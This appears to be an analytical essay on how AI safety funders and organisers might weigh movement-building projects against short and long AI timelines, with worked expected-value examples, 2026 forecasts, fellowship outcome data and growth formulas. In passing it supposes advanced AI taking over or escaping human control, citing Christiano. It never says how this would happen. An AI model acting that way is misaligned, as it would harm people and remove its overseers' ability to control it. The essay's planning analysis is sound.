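# Dividing AI safety movement building between short and long AI timelines

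## What is being divided, and between which futures

AI safety is the effort to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. Some people in the field do direct work on the problem, such as researching alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) or drafting policy. Others do movement building, which increases the people, money, skill or influence available to AI safety later. Examples include university reading groups, research fellowships, new organisations and public campaigns. The benefits of movement building are delayed, and they are worth much less if they come after transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example because it could take over from humanity if it were misaligned. Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive. A person's timelines are the probabilities they assign to the possible dates.

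Which of two grants is better can depend on when transformative AI arrives. Imagine that a funder can afford only one of two proposals. One would introduce undergraduates to AI safety, most of whom would need years of further study and work before they contributed much. The other would pay a few experienced people to brief government officials on AI risk for a year. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the first students will barely have graduated, and only the briefings could have mattered. If it arrives in 2040, most of the officials will have changed jobs and the briefing papers will describe obsolete systems, while some of the former students may be running research teams.

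### Probability times leverage

A single sum weighs such futures against each other:

*V*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*s*) × *L*(*a*, *s*), added up over all scenarios *s*

Here *V*(*a*) is the value of an activity, *P*(*s*) is the probability of a scenario, and *L*(*a*, *s*) is the activity's leverage in that scenario, meaning the expected good that a unit of effort does if the scenario occurs. Leverage therefore accounts for the chance that a project fails for reasons specific to it, and for how much others will be doing.

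The funder's case needs two scenarios, one in which the critical moment comes before 2029 and one in which it comes later. The probabilities come from two informed estimates that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Both are estimates of the chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, put the chance at around 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind the *AI 2027* scenario, put it above 50%. The leverage figures below are invented, in arbitrary units, to illustrate the calculation.

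| | Leverage if early | Leverage if later | Value at 20% early (Erdil) | Value at 50% early (Kokotajlo's minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student programme | 1 | 6 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Briefings | 10 | 3 | 4.4 | 6.5 |

With Erdil's probability, the student programme is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.0, slightly more than the briefings. With Kokotajlo's, the briefings are worth almost twice as much as the student programme. The two are worth the same when the briefings' advantage in the early scenario, weighted by its probability *p*, equals the student programme's weighted advantage in the later one: *p* × (10 − 1) = (1 − *p*) × (6 − 3), which gives *p* = 25%. Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed their probabilities were not hugely different, but with these leverages the difference is enough to change the grant decision.

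However, the leverage figures deserve as much suspicion as the probabilities, and they usually get less. If the funder has underrated the student programme and its leverage in the later scenario is 12, not 6, the break-even probability rises from 25% to 50%. Getting one leverage guess wrong by a factor of two therefore matters about as much as the whole gap between Erdil and Kokotajlo, and that is a small error for an estimate of how much good a student programme will do in the 2030s.

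Two scenarios are also a coarse division. "Later" groups 2030 with 2060, but the student programme does far better under a 2060 timeline. A more careful funder would use more scenarios and apply the figures only to the next unit of effort, since the hundredth briefing does less good than the first.

In Forethought's 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, uses a simplified version of the sum. A book takes about five years to have a real impact, counting planning, writing, publishing and the time readers need. Ord sees about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years. If the book has no leverage in that case and full leverage otherwise, it keeps 80% of the value it would have had with no deadline. On Kokotajlo's forecast, the same book keeps less than half of that value if the deadline is the arrival of superhuman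 experts.

### What counts as short

People have argued over "short" and "long" timelines for more than a decade, and the meanings of both words have changed. When Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote about timelines in 2015, a short one was within 20 years. In January 2026 the research group Forethought used "short" for AI arriving by the end of 2027. Ord's Forethought essay quotes Helen Toner's summary of the shift. Before ChatGPT, short timelines meant something like 10 to 20 years, and long timelines meant no sign of human-level AI in the next 30 years, if it came this century at all. Many staunch defenders of long timelines now expect it in 10 or 20 years, which was the old definition of short. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average forecast of the time remaining until artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with human-level abilities across the board) fell from about 50 years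 to about 5 over a five-year period.

This can mislead anyone who takes advice from the older literature. A 2015 recommendation to favour short timelines is compatible with funding doctorates, because a student who started that year had plenty of time to finish and do useful research within the 20 years. The same recommendation made in 2026 rules doctorates out. Readers can use an argument about short timelines only if they know which dates it assumes and what event those dates refer to.

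### Forecasts in late 2026

Some of the best-known AI timelines shortened abruptly in November 2026. They come from the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company reaches that milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Then on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought a "Superhuman AI Researcher" likely in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers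 with no AI. Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, had previously given even odds of reaching it before 2029.

The biggest cause was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR measures what AI systems can do, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had given it extensive access. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would have been unsurprising. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. When they kept only the model runs that matched this acceleration, the median date for the Superhuman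 AI Researcher was February 2027. Their simpler extrapolations mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

Other forecasts from the second half of the year concern different events. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gave an estimate in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, gives Patel's own expectation. A news report, Kanchwala (2026), *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, covers the forecast by Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind. Ord restated the essay's forecast in a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin on 2 July.

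| Forecaster, month in 2026 | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano in Patel, November | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, without any slowing down |
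| Patel, November | Superintelligence | Expected by 2030 |
| Hassabis in Kanchwala | Human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | Within two to three years |
| Erdil in Patel, November | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Ord in Wiblin, July | AI able to take over the world and at least doubling the pace of science | Median 2038 |

Part of the spread between 2027 and 2040 comes from the middle column. An AI that outperforms the best AI researchers could exist for some time before it transforms anything else. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord compares a superintelligence fresh from a data centre to a brilliant new graduate, who could get any entry-level job but would lack the experience to run a large company. Reaching senior performance might take another six months to 20 years, depending on the job. Christiano disagrees on the point that matters most for safety. He told Patel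 that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still leave humans with very little chance of controlling it. If that is right, the economy's slowness in absorbing AI gives the safety movement no extra time.

The milestone that sets the deadline also depends on what is being built. Ord chose transformative AI because it is likely to seriously disrupt plans that come to fruition afterwards. A programme that trains alignment researchers may face an earlier deadline, since its graduates become much less useful once AI systems do research better than people. The automation of research is less clearly a deadline for a campaign that builds public support for regulation, and that support might even matter most then.

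The main difficulty in relying on the November revision is that outsiders cannot check it. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. The extrapolations also have weaknesses. One extrapolation uses self-reported productivity gains, which Lifland and colleagues concede may be too bullish.

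Ramez Naam (2026) raises a different objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He disputes measurements of the "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. METR estimates it from benchmark tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's 20 November report on public models, concluded that the capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Naam compared extrapolations of METR's measurements with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's, and the gap was growing.

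Naam's comparison is a good reason not to infer a model's usefulness at work from a benchmark. It is a weaker objection to the November revision. Lifland and colleagues had already written in August that anchoring their model to time horizons had "huge weaknesses", and had come to prefer estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers. The November numbers depend mainly on METR's judgement of how fast research is actually moving inside one company. That judgement could be wrong, but a gap between benchmarks and office work does not show that it is.

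Forecasters' recent record also counts against assuming that they exaggerate. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, as did Todd. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Eighteen months is a short test, and it is more relevant to forecasts for 2028 than to forecasts for the 2040s.

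### The case for broad timelines

In his Forethought essay, Ord rejects the choice between short and long timelines. His central claim is that the right response to lasting expert disagreement is a broad probability distribution over dates. His own distribution has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years.

The argument has two parts. First, well-informed people from different fields disagree, and they bring evidence and rules of thumb that no single person is in a good position to judge. Anyone who settles on a narrow range of years must therefore think it very unlikely that equally capable people on the other side see matters more clearly, even though the other side would do so half the time if the two were truly equal. Second, the experts' own probability distributions are broad. Ord's main example is Kokotajlo, a leading figure among those who expect short timelines. The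 distribution Ord quotes for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaks in 2028 but gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Its median is 2030, and its 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. It puts 28% on the current American presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after and 24% on everything beyond. A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would have about a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one.

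Kokotajlo has since revised those figures. The November update gives 35–65% before 2028 for essentially the same milestone, and by the end of that month Kokotajlo put the chance of AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029 above 50%. The revision weakens Ord's illustration more than the argument, because the new forecast still leaves at least a third of the probability for later years and Erdil's median for full automation remains more than a decade away. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collected reactions to METR's assessment and found many people reconsidering their dates and many others unmoved.

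One could object that people who have seen the evidence inside Anthropic know more than the rest, so their views deserve more weight. This objection would be stronger if they agreed on what the evidence means, but METR reports that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both significantly uncertain. A more awkward objection for those who want to keep using 2038 is that if the spread of expert opinion justifies the distribution, the distribution has to change when the experts change their minds. In July, four months before METR's assessment appeared, Ord told Wiblin that arrival within nine months was possible though unlikely. The same method applied in December would presumably put more weight on the next few years. It is hard to say how much more, because several of the November revisions respond to a single report and shouldn't be counted as separate pieces of evidence.

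Erdil and Kokotajlo can both hold broad distributions and still fall on opposite sides of the 25% line in the worked example, so breadth alone does not determine what the funder should do. Ord suggests that averaging the distributions of experts who disagree is a reasonable approach. An equal mixture of these two gives at least a 35% chance of the early scenario. At 35%, the briefings are worth about 5.5 and the student programme about 4.3. The briefings come out ahead, even though the early scenario is still the less likely one, because their leverage there is so high. Ord thinks that in many disputes over timelines, one side stresses early dates because so much would depend on them, the other stresses later dates because they are more probable, and both can be right about the same distribution.

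## How long movement building takes to pay off

The choice between the student programme and the briefings depended on how soon each would do any good. The payoff delay of a movement-building project is the time from its start to its first useful effect on AI safety. This delay should be easier to estimate than the arrival date of transformative AI, because organisers have run student groups, courses and fellowships for years and could have kept records. Few have kept good ones, so most of the delays that people use in planning are guesses.

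### When an hour of work is worth most

In 2014 Toby Ord wrote an essay for the Global Priorities Project about when to work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. The main reason to wait is what Ord calls nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take or how best to act on it. Someone could spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, then find that another part of the problem mattered more or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway.

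Ord gives four considerations against this. The first is course setting, which means choosing a field's direction and steering it that way. Earlier corrections do more good because less effort has gone in the wrong direction. The second is self-improvement, which covers education, better management and lasting political influence. These are worth more to someone with many years left to use them. The third is growth, which means anything that increases the labour available later. Money in the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. A movement can grow by a double-digit percentage every year, since recruits recruit others, until the people who are easiest to reach have joined. The fourth is serial depth, which means that some work has to happen in stages, just as a builder has to finish the first storey of a skyscraper before starting the second. Ord is least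 sure how much this matters, because examples from business suggest a lead time of a couple of years at most.

Nearsightedness is also largely not a problem for money, influence and committed people, since a movement can direct them at whatever turns out to be important. Ord therefore recommended movement building and course setting first and specialised research later, with some early research to inform the choice of direction and give the field academic credibility. He suggested that specific research done in 2014 might have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while labour spent on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much. An early hour of movement building "could very well produce a hundred extra hours" of labour later.

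These judgements depended on the forecasts of the time. Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers. That put most of the risk 25 to 35 years away. Ord advised favouring movement building and course setting for "the next decade", which ended in 2024. The same considerations still apply in 2026, but their weights have changed. Someone who expects superhuman AI in 2028 can already study systems much like the ones that will matter, so nearsightedness is a poor reason for them to wait. On that forecast, the movement's growth also has only two years to compound. Even someone who shares Erdil's 2040 median for full automation has about half the time Ord assumed.

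Ord also warned against building a movement as quickly as possible, because rapid growth could dilute it, change its core values or make it more likely to collapse. Organisers have to weigh these risks against the benefit of having more people sooner. Short timelines weaken part of this warning, since a collapse in 2032 would not matter if transformative AI arrived in 2029. But losing good judgement within a year of expanding would harm the movement's work on any timeline.

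### A local group that takes nineteen years

Chris Leong's *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?* (2022) uses a hypothetical local AI safety group to illustrate how much time growth needs. The calendar years below assume that the group started when Leong was writing.

| Stage | Length | Complete by |
|---|---|---|
| Develop a solid set of programmes | 2 years | 2024 |
| Scale up the group | 2 years | 2026 |
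| Run it at full size | 5 years | 2031 |
| Members become capable researchers | 5 years | 2036 |
| Members do effective research | 5 years | 2041 |

The total is 19 years. Running the group for several years matters because, on a naive count, five cohorts produce five times as many researchers as one. Leong concluded that movement building could face a time crunch well before technical research does, and might already face one. Potential organisers should therefore start sooner.

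The nineteen years end when the last members to join have finished five years of research, but the first useful effect comes much earlier. On Leong's figures, someone who joins on the opening day contributes after five years, and the first members of the scaled-up group contribute after nine. Leong's four years of development and scaling also look slow compared with the growth of some organisations. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, reports in *AI safety fieldbuilding* that it has seen several projects go from a pilot to reaching hundreds of people within a year or two. Kairos, which supports university groups, expanded one of its programmes from 15 student organisers a semester to more than 100 while its team was still very small.

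Thomas Woodside disagreed most strongly in the replies, arguing that on short timelines the critical period for undergraduate outreach had already passed. He expected recruiting undergraduates not to matter at all if AGI was five years away, and thought the time for it was almost over if AGI was ten years away. Leong added a note calling this view plausible and explaining that the post was mainly for readers with longer timelines.

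Woodside exempted outreach to executives, policymakers and established machine learning researchers, which runs on a different schedule. Aaron Scher thought the critical period for persuading people at graduate level and above might be the last five years before AGI. Leong pointed out, however, that outreach had concentrated on junior people because they have more time and tend to be more open to new ideas, so a movement that can recruit only senior people has a harder job.

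Another commenter, Justis, questioned the five years of training, because many leading safety researchers seemed to have made strong contributions almost immediately or after about a year. If that is typical, someone who joins Leong's group on the day it opens contributes after one year, and the total falls to 15 years. Training time affects when the first useful effect occurs more than any other figure in the example, and some programmes have data on it.

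### What fellowships and courses have measured

The most detailed records come from MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors. In 2024, 36 scholars took part in an extension of its main programme. When MATS followed up about five months after the programme, 61% were working full-time on AI safety and 22% were doing some safety-related work. Three quarters had published results, including forum posts and code.

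A broader MATS survey covered alumni of its first four programmes, which ran between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023, and had 72 responses by mid-2024. Of the respondents, 49% were employed or interning in AI alignment or control and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%. Only 46% of alumni responded, which implies about 157 alumni in all, so the true share could be anywhere from 36%, if no non-respondent worked in the field, to 90%, if all of them did. People who have left a field are probably less likely to answer its surveys.

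A third set of responses, from 123 alumni in 2025, gives a rough idea of how long publication takes. In MATS's table by cohort, about 22 of 30 respondents from the seventh programme had published something since taking part, compared with about 12 of 33 from the eighth, the newest in the survey. The obvious explanation is that the seventh cohort had had more time, though the samples are small and MATS warns of a strong bias towards engaged alumni. The write-up is also inconsistent about jobs. The share working at AI safety organisations is 83% or more in every cohort listed in the table, but 50–80% or more in the summary.

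In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay compiled 647 profiles of people who had attended nine fellowships. He found that 11% did another fellowship afterwards and about 80% seemed still to be working in AI safety. The 80% is a rough estimate, because Clay took the profiles from LinkedIn, missing anyone who did not list the fellowship there, and judged quickly by eye whether each job counted as AI safety.

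None of these figures shows what the fellows would have done otherwise. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Laura Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. Only two had published the response rate behind their outcome claims. Thomas-Walters also found that 30% of respondents to the 2024 MATS survey would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen might well have entered the field anyway. Even a recruit who would not have entered it adds little if an equally good candidate would have taken the same job.

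Thomas-Walters proposed comparing applicants who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one, using existing application scores and public career records. In the discussion that followed, others suggested randomising admissions. Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, objected that the field may have only a few years, so every cohort matters and a worse selection of fellows would waste scarce mentors' time. Kidd also estimated that the most important results, such as new organisations and field-defining research, typically appear 6 to 18 months after the programme. That delay is a reasonable objection to a new trial, but a much weaker one to the retrospective comparison, because the people in it applied years ago.

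Research fellowships may pay off too late if the November forecasts are right. By Kidd's estimate, someone who finishes a fellowship in the summer of 2027 would do their most important work between early 2028 and early 2029, by which time Lifland and colleagues think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably exist. This may be less of a problem for the organisations that MATS alumni start than for their research.

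The best evidence on introductory courses is BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*. BlueDot offered places to 342 people and judged that 18 of them (5%) were already working on AI safety. About two years later, it searched for them online and surveyed them, and concluded that 123 (37%) were working on AI safety roughly full-time. The course did not cause all of this increase. Of the 105 additional people, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work in the field, and BlueDot claims to have accelerated their careers. It credits itself with recruiting most of the other 20, who had expressed no such interest.

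Programmes that mostly speed up people who would have entered the field anyway compare much better with programmes that find new people when timelines are short than when they are long. Suppose that the course caused all 20 recruits to enter the field and brought the other 85 in earlier, by an invented figure of six months. If transformative AI arrives two years after they start work, the recruits will have added 40 person-years and the accelerated group 42.5. If it arrives after twenty years, the recruits will have added 400 person-years, assuming they all stay, and the accelerated group still only 42.5.

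More recent claims about courses are harder to use. BlueDot Impact advertises that a quarter of its graduates land impactful roles within six months but, as Thomas-Walters complains, it doesn't define an impactful role. 80,000 Hours credits BlueDot with nearly 1,000 alumni in full-time AI safety jobs, whereas BlueDot claims only "100s" on its *Technical AI Safety* course page. In October 2026 Dewi Erwan of BlueDot Impact estimated that two to three thousand people worked full-time on making AI go well. If the higher alumni count is right, between a third and a half of them have taken a BlueDot course, which would be stronger evidence of how common the courses are than of their effects.

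### How people in the field say they got there

In a 2023 survey by Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks, or likely to do so, named the main influences on their careers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Asya Bergal, 2026) reports that a quarter listed a university group among their top four. A fifth listed 80,000 Hours, and 12% listed conferences run by the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. Only 2% listed MATS.

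Bergal notes several weaknesses in the sample. Some respondents came through the organisations whose influence was in question, and the funder's name on the survey may have prompted respondents to think of its grantees. The answers mostly describe influences between 2020 and 2022. A further problem for estimating delays is that university groups had been recruiting for years, while MATS had only just started, so few people in the field could have come through it by 2023. A survey of people already in a field will always overrepresent influences that have had time to work, and it cannot show how many others had the same influences but did something else.

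The individual stories that Bergal collected show why it is hard to give a single figure for the delay. In 2015 Marius Hobbhahn, in the first week of university, received a copy of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Hobbhahn began AI safety research in 2022, joined MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems. The payoff took seven or eight years if measured from the book, but was much quicker if measured from MATS, and Hobbhahn says that Apollo would not exist without the programme. But Hobbhahn might never have joined MATS if nobody had been handing out books in 2015. Quick programmes partly depend on people whom slower ones recruited years earlier, so quick results will be harder to achieve if that recruitment stops.

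Others moved much faster. At a workshop in 2022, Max Nadeau, then a student, met a researcher who offered him a job teaching at a machine learning bootcamp, with three weeks to learn the material. The job led to an internship at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. One commenter on Bergal's essay had seen many people, including some university students, go from first engagement to useful work in less than a year, and another had seen school students do the same. These are selected cases, so they show that such speed is possible, but not how common it is.

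A more pessimistic commenter expected transformative progress around 2028 and guessed that half of those who start studying AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability. In this commenter's view, recruiters should already put less effort into the earliest stages of training. Someone else replied that very little of the impact of people in AI safety comes from research, and both agreed that the argument applies much less to policy and communications. A recruiter who takes the worry seriously could look for different people rather than stop recruiting.

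### Putting a price on delay

The Center for AI Safety, a research and field-building organisation, commissioned a model in which research loses 20% of its value for each year it is delayed. The model's unit is the quality-adjusted research year: a year of work done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them). The modellers give other work more or less weight depending on who does it, on what and when. Third-year undergraduates would need roughly eight years to finish a doctorate, and by then a research year would be worth 0.8⁸, or about 17%, of one today.

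Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* applies the model to four programmes. The table gives their estimated research years per million dollars before and after adjusting for changes in productivity over a career, people leaving AI research, and the time discount.

| Programme | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for school students | 340 | 4.7 | About 70 times |
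| Summer course for undergraduates | 1,000 | 19 | About 50 times |
| Undergraduate research stipends | 18,000 | 340 | About 50 times |
| Student group at a top university | 2,800 | 140 | About 20 times |

The student group loses least because some of its members are already doctoral students and will start research soon. The school programme loses most. The student group's ranking depends heavily on the discount rate: it ranks first of the four at very high rates and joint last at very low ones.

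The Center for AI Safety describes most of the model's inputs as first-pass guesses, often made after "a short moment of thought", and its staff had not discussed the Atlas figures with that programme's key organisers. The model discounts later research by 20% a year on the assumption that research fields grow exponentially at first, so early work has more influence. The modellers accept that others might think research becomes more valuable over time, as better AI models become available to study. If its value rose by 20% a year instead, matching one research year today would take 0.23 research years in eight years' time rather than six, a 26-fold difference.

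The 20% also does not depend mainly on a forecast of transformative AI. Adding a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, at a constant yearly rate, leaves a 33% chance that a student will finish an eight-year path before it arrives. It would then take about 18 research years in the 2030s to match one today.

*Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, an outside evaluation by Arb Research, puts the programme's spending at about $30,000 per new researcher. If each new researcher does the equivalent of ten discounted years of research, that is 333 research years per million dollars, close to the model's 340 for undergraduate stipends. But the ten years are also an assumption, and a generous one for anyone who expects transformative AI within three years.

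The model counts only research, so it assigns no value to the work of politicians and lobbyists. For a funder choosing between funding students and funding briefings, this is a larger gap.

### Delays by activity

The evidence is even thinner outside research training. Senior recruits should be able to contribute quickly because they already have skills and contacts, but their transition into the field can be slow. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 people with an average of 15 years' professional experience who found entering the field the most complicated career change they had made. The group is too small to establish a typical delay, but it casts doubt on any assumption that senior recruits start contributing within weeks.

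The one count of support among policymakers comes from the campaign group ControlAI itself. Gabriel Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, reports that ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 of them supported its campaign on superintelligence and binding regulation. A lawmaker's support is useful if it leads to action, and how long that takes depends on elections, governments and parliamentary time.

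Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) lists several activities that pay off slowly. Outreach to school and college students is worth much less if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027 than if that happens in 2035 or 2045. Supporting candidates for junior political office pays off slowly because they need time to rise. Developing a robust AI safety community in China will probably also take a long time. The nearest precedent may be the field of AI governance. In the broad timelines essay for Forethought, Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe ten years earlier, when Dafoe was trying to found the field, which now has hundreds of practitioners. A field in China could grow faster by borrowing from existing work, or more slowly because of political obstacles.

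| Activity | Payoff delay | Measured or guessed |
|---|---|---|
| Senior recruitment | A few months to two years | Guess |
| Policymaker education | About a year to win lawmakers' support; longer to change law | Support measured by ControlAI (Alfour); the rest is a guess |
| Fellowships | About 5 months to full-time work for 61% of one group; 6–18 months to the most important results | First figure measured by MATS; second is Kidd's estimate |
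| Student groups | Under a year for some members, five to nine years for many | Guess, from individual careers and Leong's example |
| School outreach | Usually eight years or more, with rare exceptions under a year | Guess |
| Public campaigns | One or two years to visible support; unknown for policy | Guess |
| Building a field in China | Around ten years | Guess, by analogy with AI governance |

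The time a fellowship takes to pay off is counted from the fellow's arrival, so anyone founding one has to add the time needed to raise money, hire staff and attract mentors. An existing fellowship can admit more people almost immediately if it has enough mentors. The difference could be a year or more, which is a large share of the time available on a short timeline.

### Growth against the risk of being too late

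The risk of coming too late reduces the value of Ord's book to 80% of what it would otherwise be, so the book remains the best choice if it would otherwise have been at least 1.25 times as good as the quickest alternative (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). In the Forethought essay, Ord guesses that a person's best option, if it takes five to ten years to pay off, will still be the best about half the time after allowing for timelines, partly because people's best options are often several times better than their second best.

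That guess depends heavily on the forecast. If the chance of arrival is a constant 50% in every five-year period, a project with a five-year delay must be twice as good as an immediate one, and a project with a ten-year delay four times as good. At the constant rate implied by Kokotajlo's minimum of 50% before 2029, the delayed project must be more than five times as good for a five-year delay and about 27 times as good for a ten-year one, and few projects beat the next-best option by that much.

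Movement building has an advantage that a book lacks, because its results can multiply. Suppose one hour of labour invested in a movement grows at a continuous rate *g*, so that after *t* years there are e^(*gt*) hours. Suppose also that transformative AI arrives at a constant rate λ per year, so that the chance it has not yet arrived after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). If labour is worthless after the arrival, the expected useful labour is

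e^(*gt*) × e^(−λ*t*) = e^((*g* − λ)*t*)

This is greater than the original hour only if *g* is greater than λ. Growth has to be faster than the arrival rate.

For a 50% chance of arrival within five years, λ is ln 2 ÷ 5, or about 14% a year. Forethought puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community at 10–25% a year, which is 9.5–22% as a continuous rate. Growth at the low end is too slow to exceed λ, but growth at the high end is fast enough. Over five years, one hour becomes 1.61 hours at 10% annual growth and 3.05 hours at 25%. Halving these for the risk of being too late leaves 0.81 and 1.53 hours.

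| Forecast | Arrival rate | Annual growth needed to break even | Value of one hour after 5 years at 10% growth | At 25% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% within five years (Ord) | 4.5% | 4.6% | 1.29 | 2.44 |
| 50% within five years | 14% | 15% | 0.81 | 1.53 |
| 50% before 2029 (Kokotajlo's minimum) | 33% | 39% | 0.31 | 0.59 |

Both growth rates are fast enough on Ord's forecast, but neither is on Kokotajlo's. The AI safety field has grown faster than either rate. 80,000 Hours reports a 3,000% increase, from a few dozen full-time workers in 2017 to more than a thousand in 2025, which is about 54% a year and would pass even Kokotajlo's minimum. However, the field started from almost nothing, and some of its growth came from public interest in AI after language models improved, which movement builders can't count on producing themselves. Thomas-Walters quotes an estimate that research programmes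 will graduate 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026 alone, about as many as already work in the field, while experienced mentors and managers are scarce. Many of those fellows may wait some time for a useful job.

We can use the same formula to check Ord's hundred hours. One hour grows to a hundred in about 21 years at 25% a year, and in 48 years at 10%. The estimate was optimistic but possible when Ord expected to have 25 to 35 years. Over five years, the same rates turn one hour into between 1.6 and 3 hours. Using the hundredfold figure on a five-year timeline therefore requires a different justification, such as an unusually easy opportunity to recruit someone ready to start work.

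The formula doesn't account for diminishing returns, since it gives every later hour the same value as the first. Growth in the formula also starts immediately, but recruits often need training before they can contribute or recruit anyone else.

The constant arrival rate is also a simplification, and it matters most for the activities that take longest to pay off. At a constant rate, Ord's 20% chance of arrival within five years would become 99% within a century, yet Ord leaves a 10% chance of a longer wait. Suppose a planner gives equal odds to the arrival rates in the first and last rows of the table. The chance of no arrival within five years is about 50%, as in the middle row. But the chance of no arrival within twenty years is 21%, compared with 6% in the middle row, because if there is no arrival in the first few years, the slower rate is probably the correct one. For this planner,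 with 10% annual growth, an hour invested today is worth an expected 0.80 hours after five years and 1.38 after twenty, if the movement can keep growing that long.

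## Diminishing returns and the case for early scenarios

The growth formula leaves out diminishing returns, and allowing for them can change which arrival date a person should prepare for. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argued on these grounds that the AI safety field might be doing too little about early arrival, even though early arrival was unlikely.

The argument has three premises. Nobody knows when the world will need a solution to AI safety. Extra work on the problem has diminishing returns. And if AI arrives late, the problem will have received more work, because people will have had more years to work on it, in a richer world that probably pays it more attention. A unit of work therefore does more good if AI arrives early, because less other work will have been done. Only people who are active now can prepare for early arrival, whereas many who are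 still at school will be able to help if AI arrives late.

This claim is about the leverage term in the sum of probability times leverage. Cotton-Barratt defined early scenarios as those where roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years, by 2035, and late scenarios as those where it arrives in the 50 years after that. The comparison leaves out even later arrivals because work done in 2015 would probably matter less to them.

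### Why extra work does less and less

Cotton-Barratt had defended the second premise in an earlier article, *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. It models a problem as solved once total effort reaches a threshold, *D*, with nothing gained before then. People can estimate *D* fairly well for some projects, such as giving every child a laptop, but for others, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down human values precisely, they don't know it even to the nearest factor of ten. As a rough test, a problem belongs to the second group if no tenfold range of difficulty seems more than 30% likely to contain *D*.

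The simplest way to represent such ignorance is to spread the probability evenly over a logarithmic scale, from the lowest plausible difficulty *x* to the highest, *y*. *D* is then as likely to lie between 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000. The chance that a total effort of *z* will be enough is

*P*(*z*) = ln(*z* ÷ *x*) ÷ ln(*y* ÷ *x*)

and the chance that one more unit of effort makes the difference is the slope of this curve:

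d*P*/d*z* = 1 ÷ (*z* × ln(*y* ÷ *x*))

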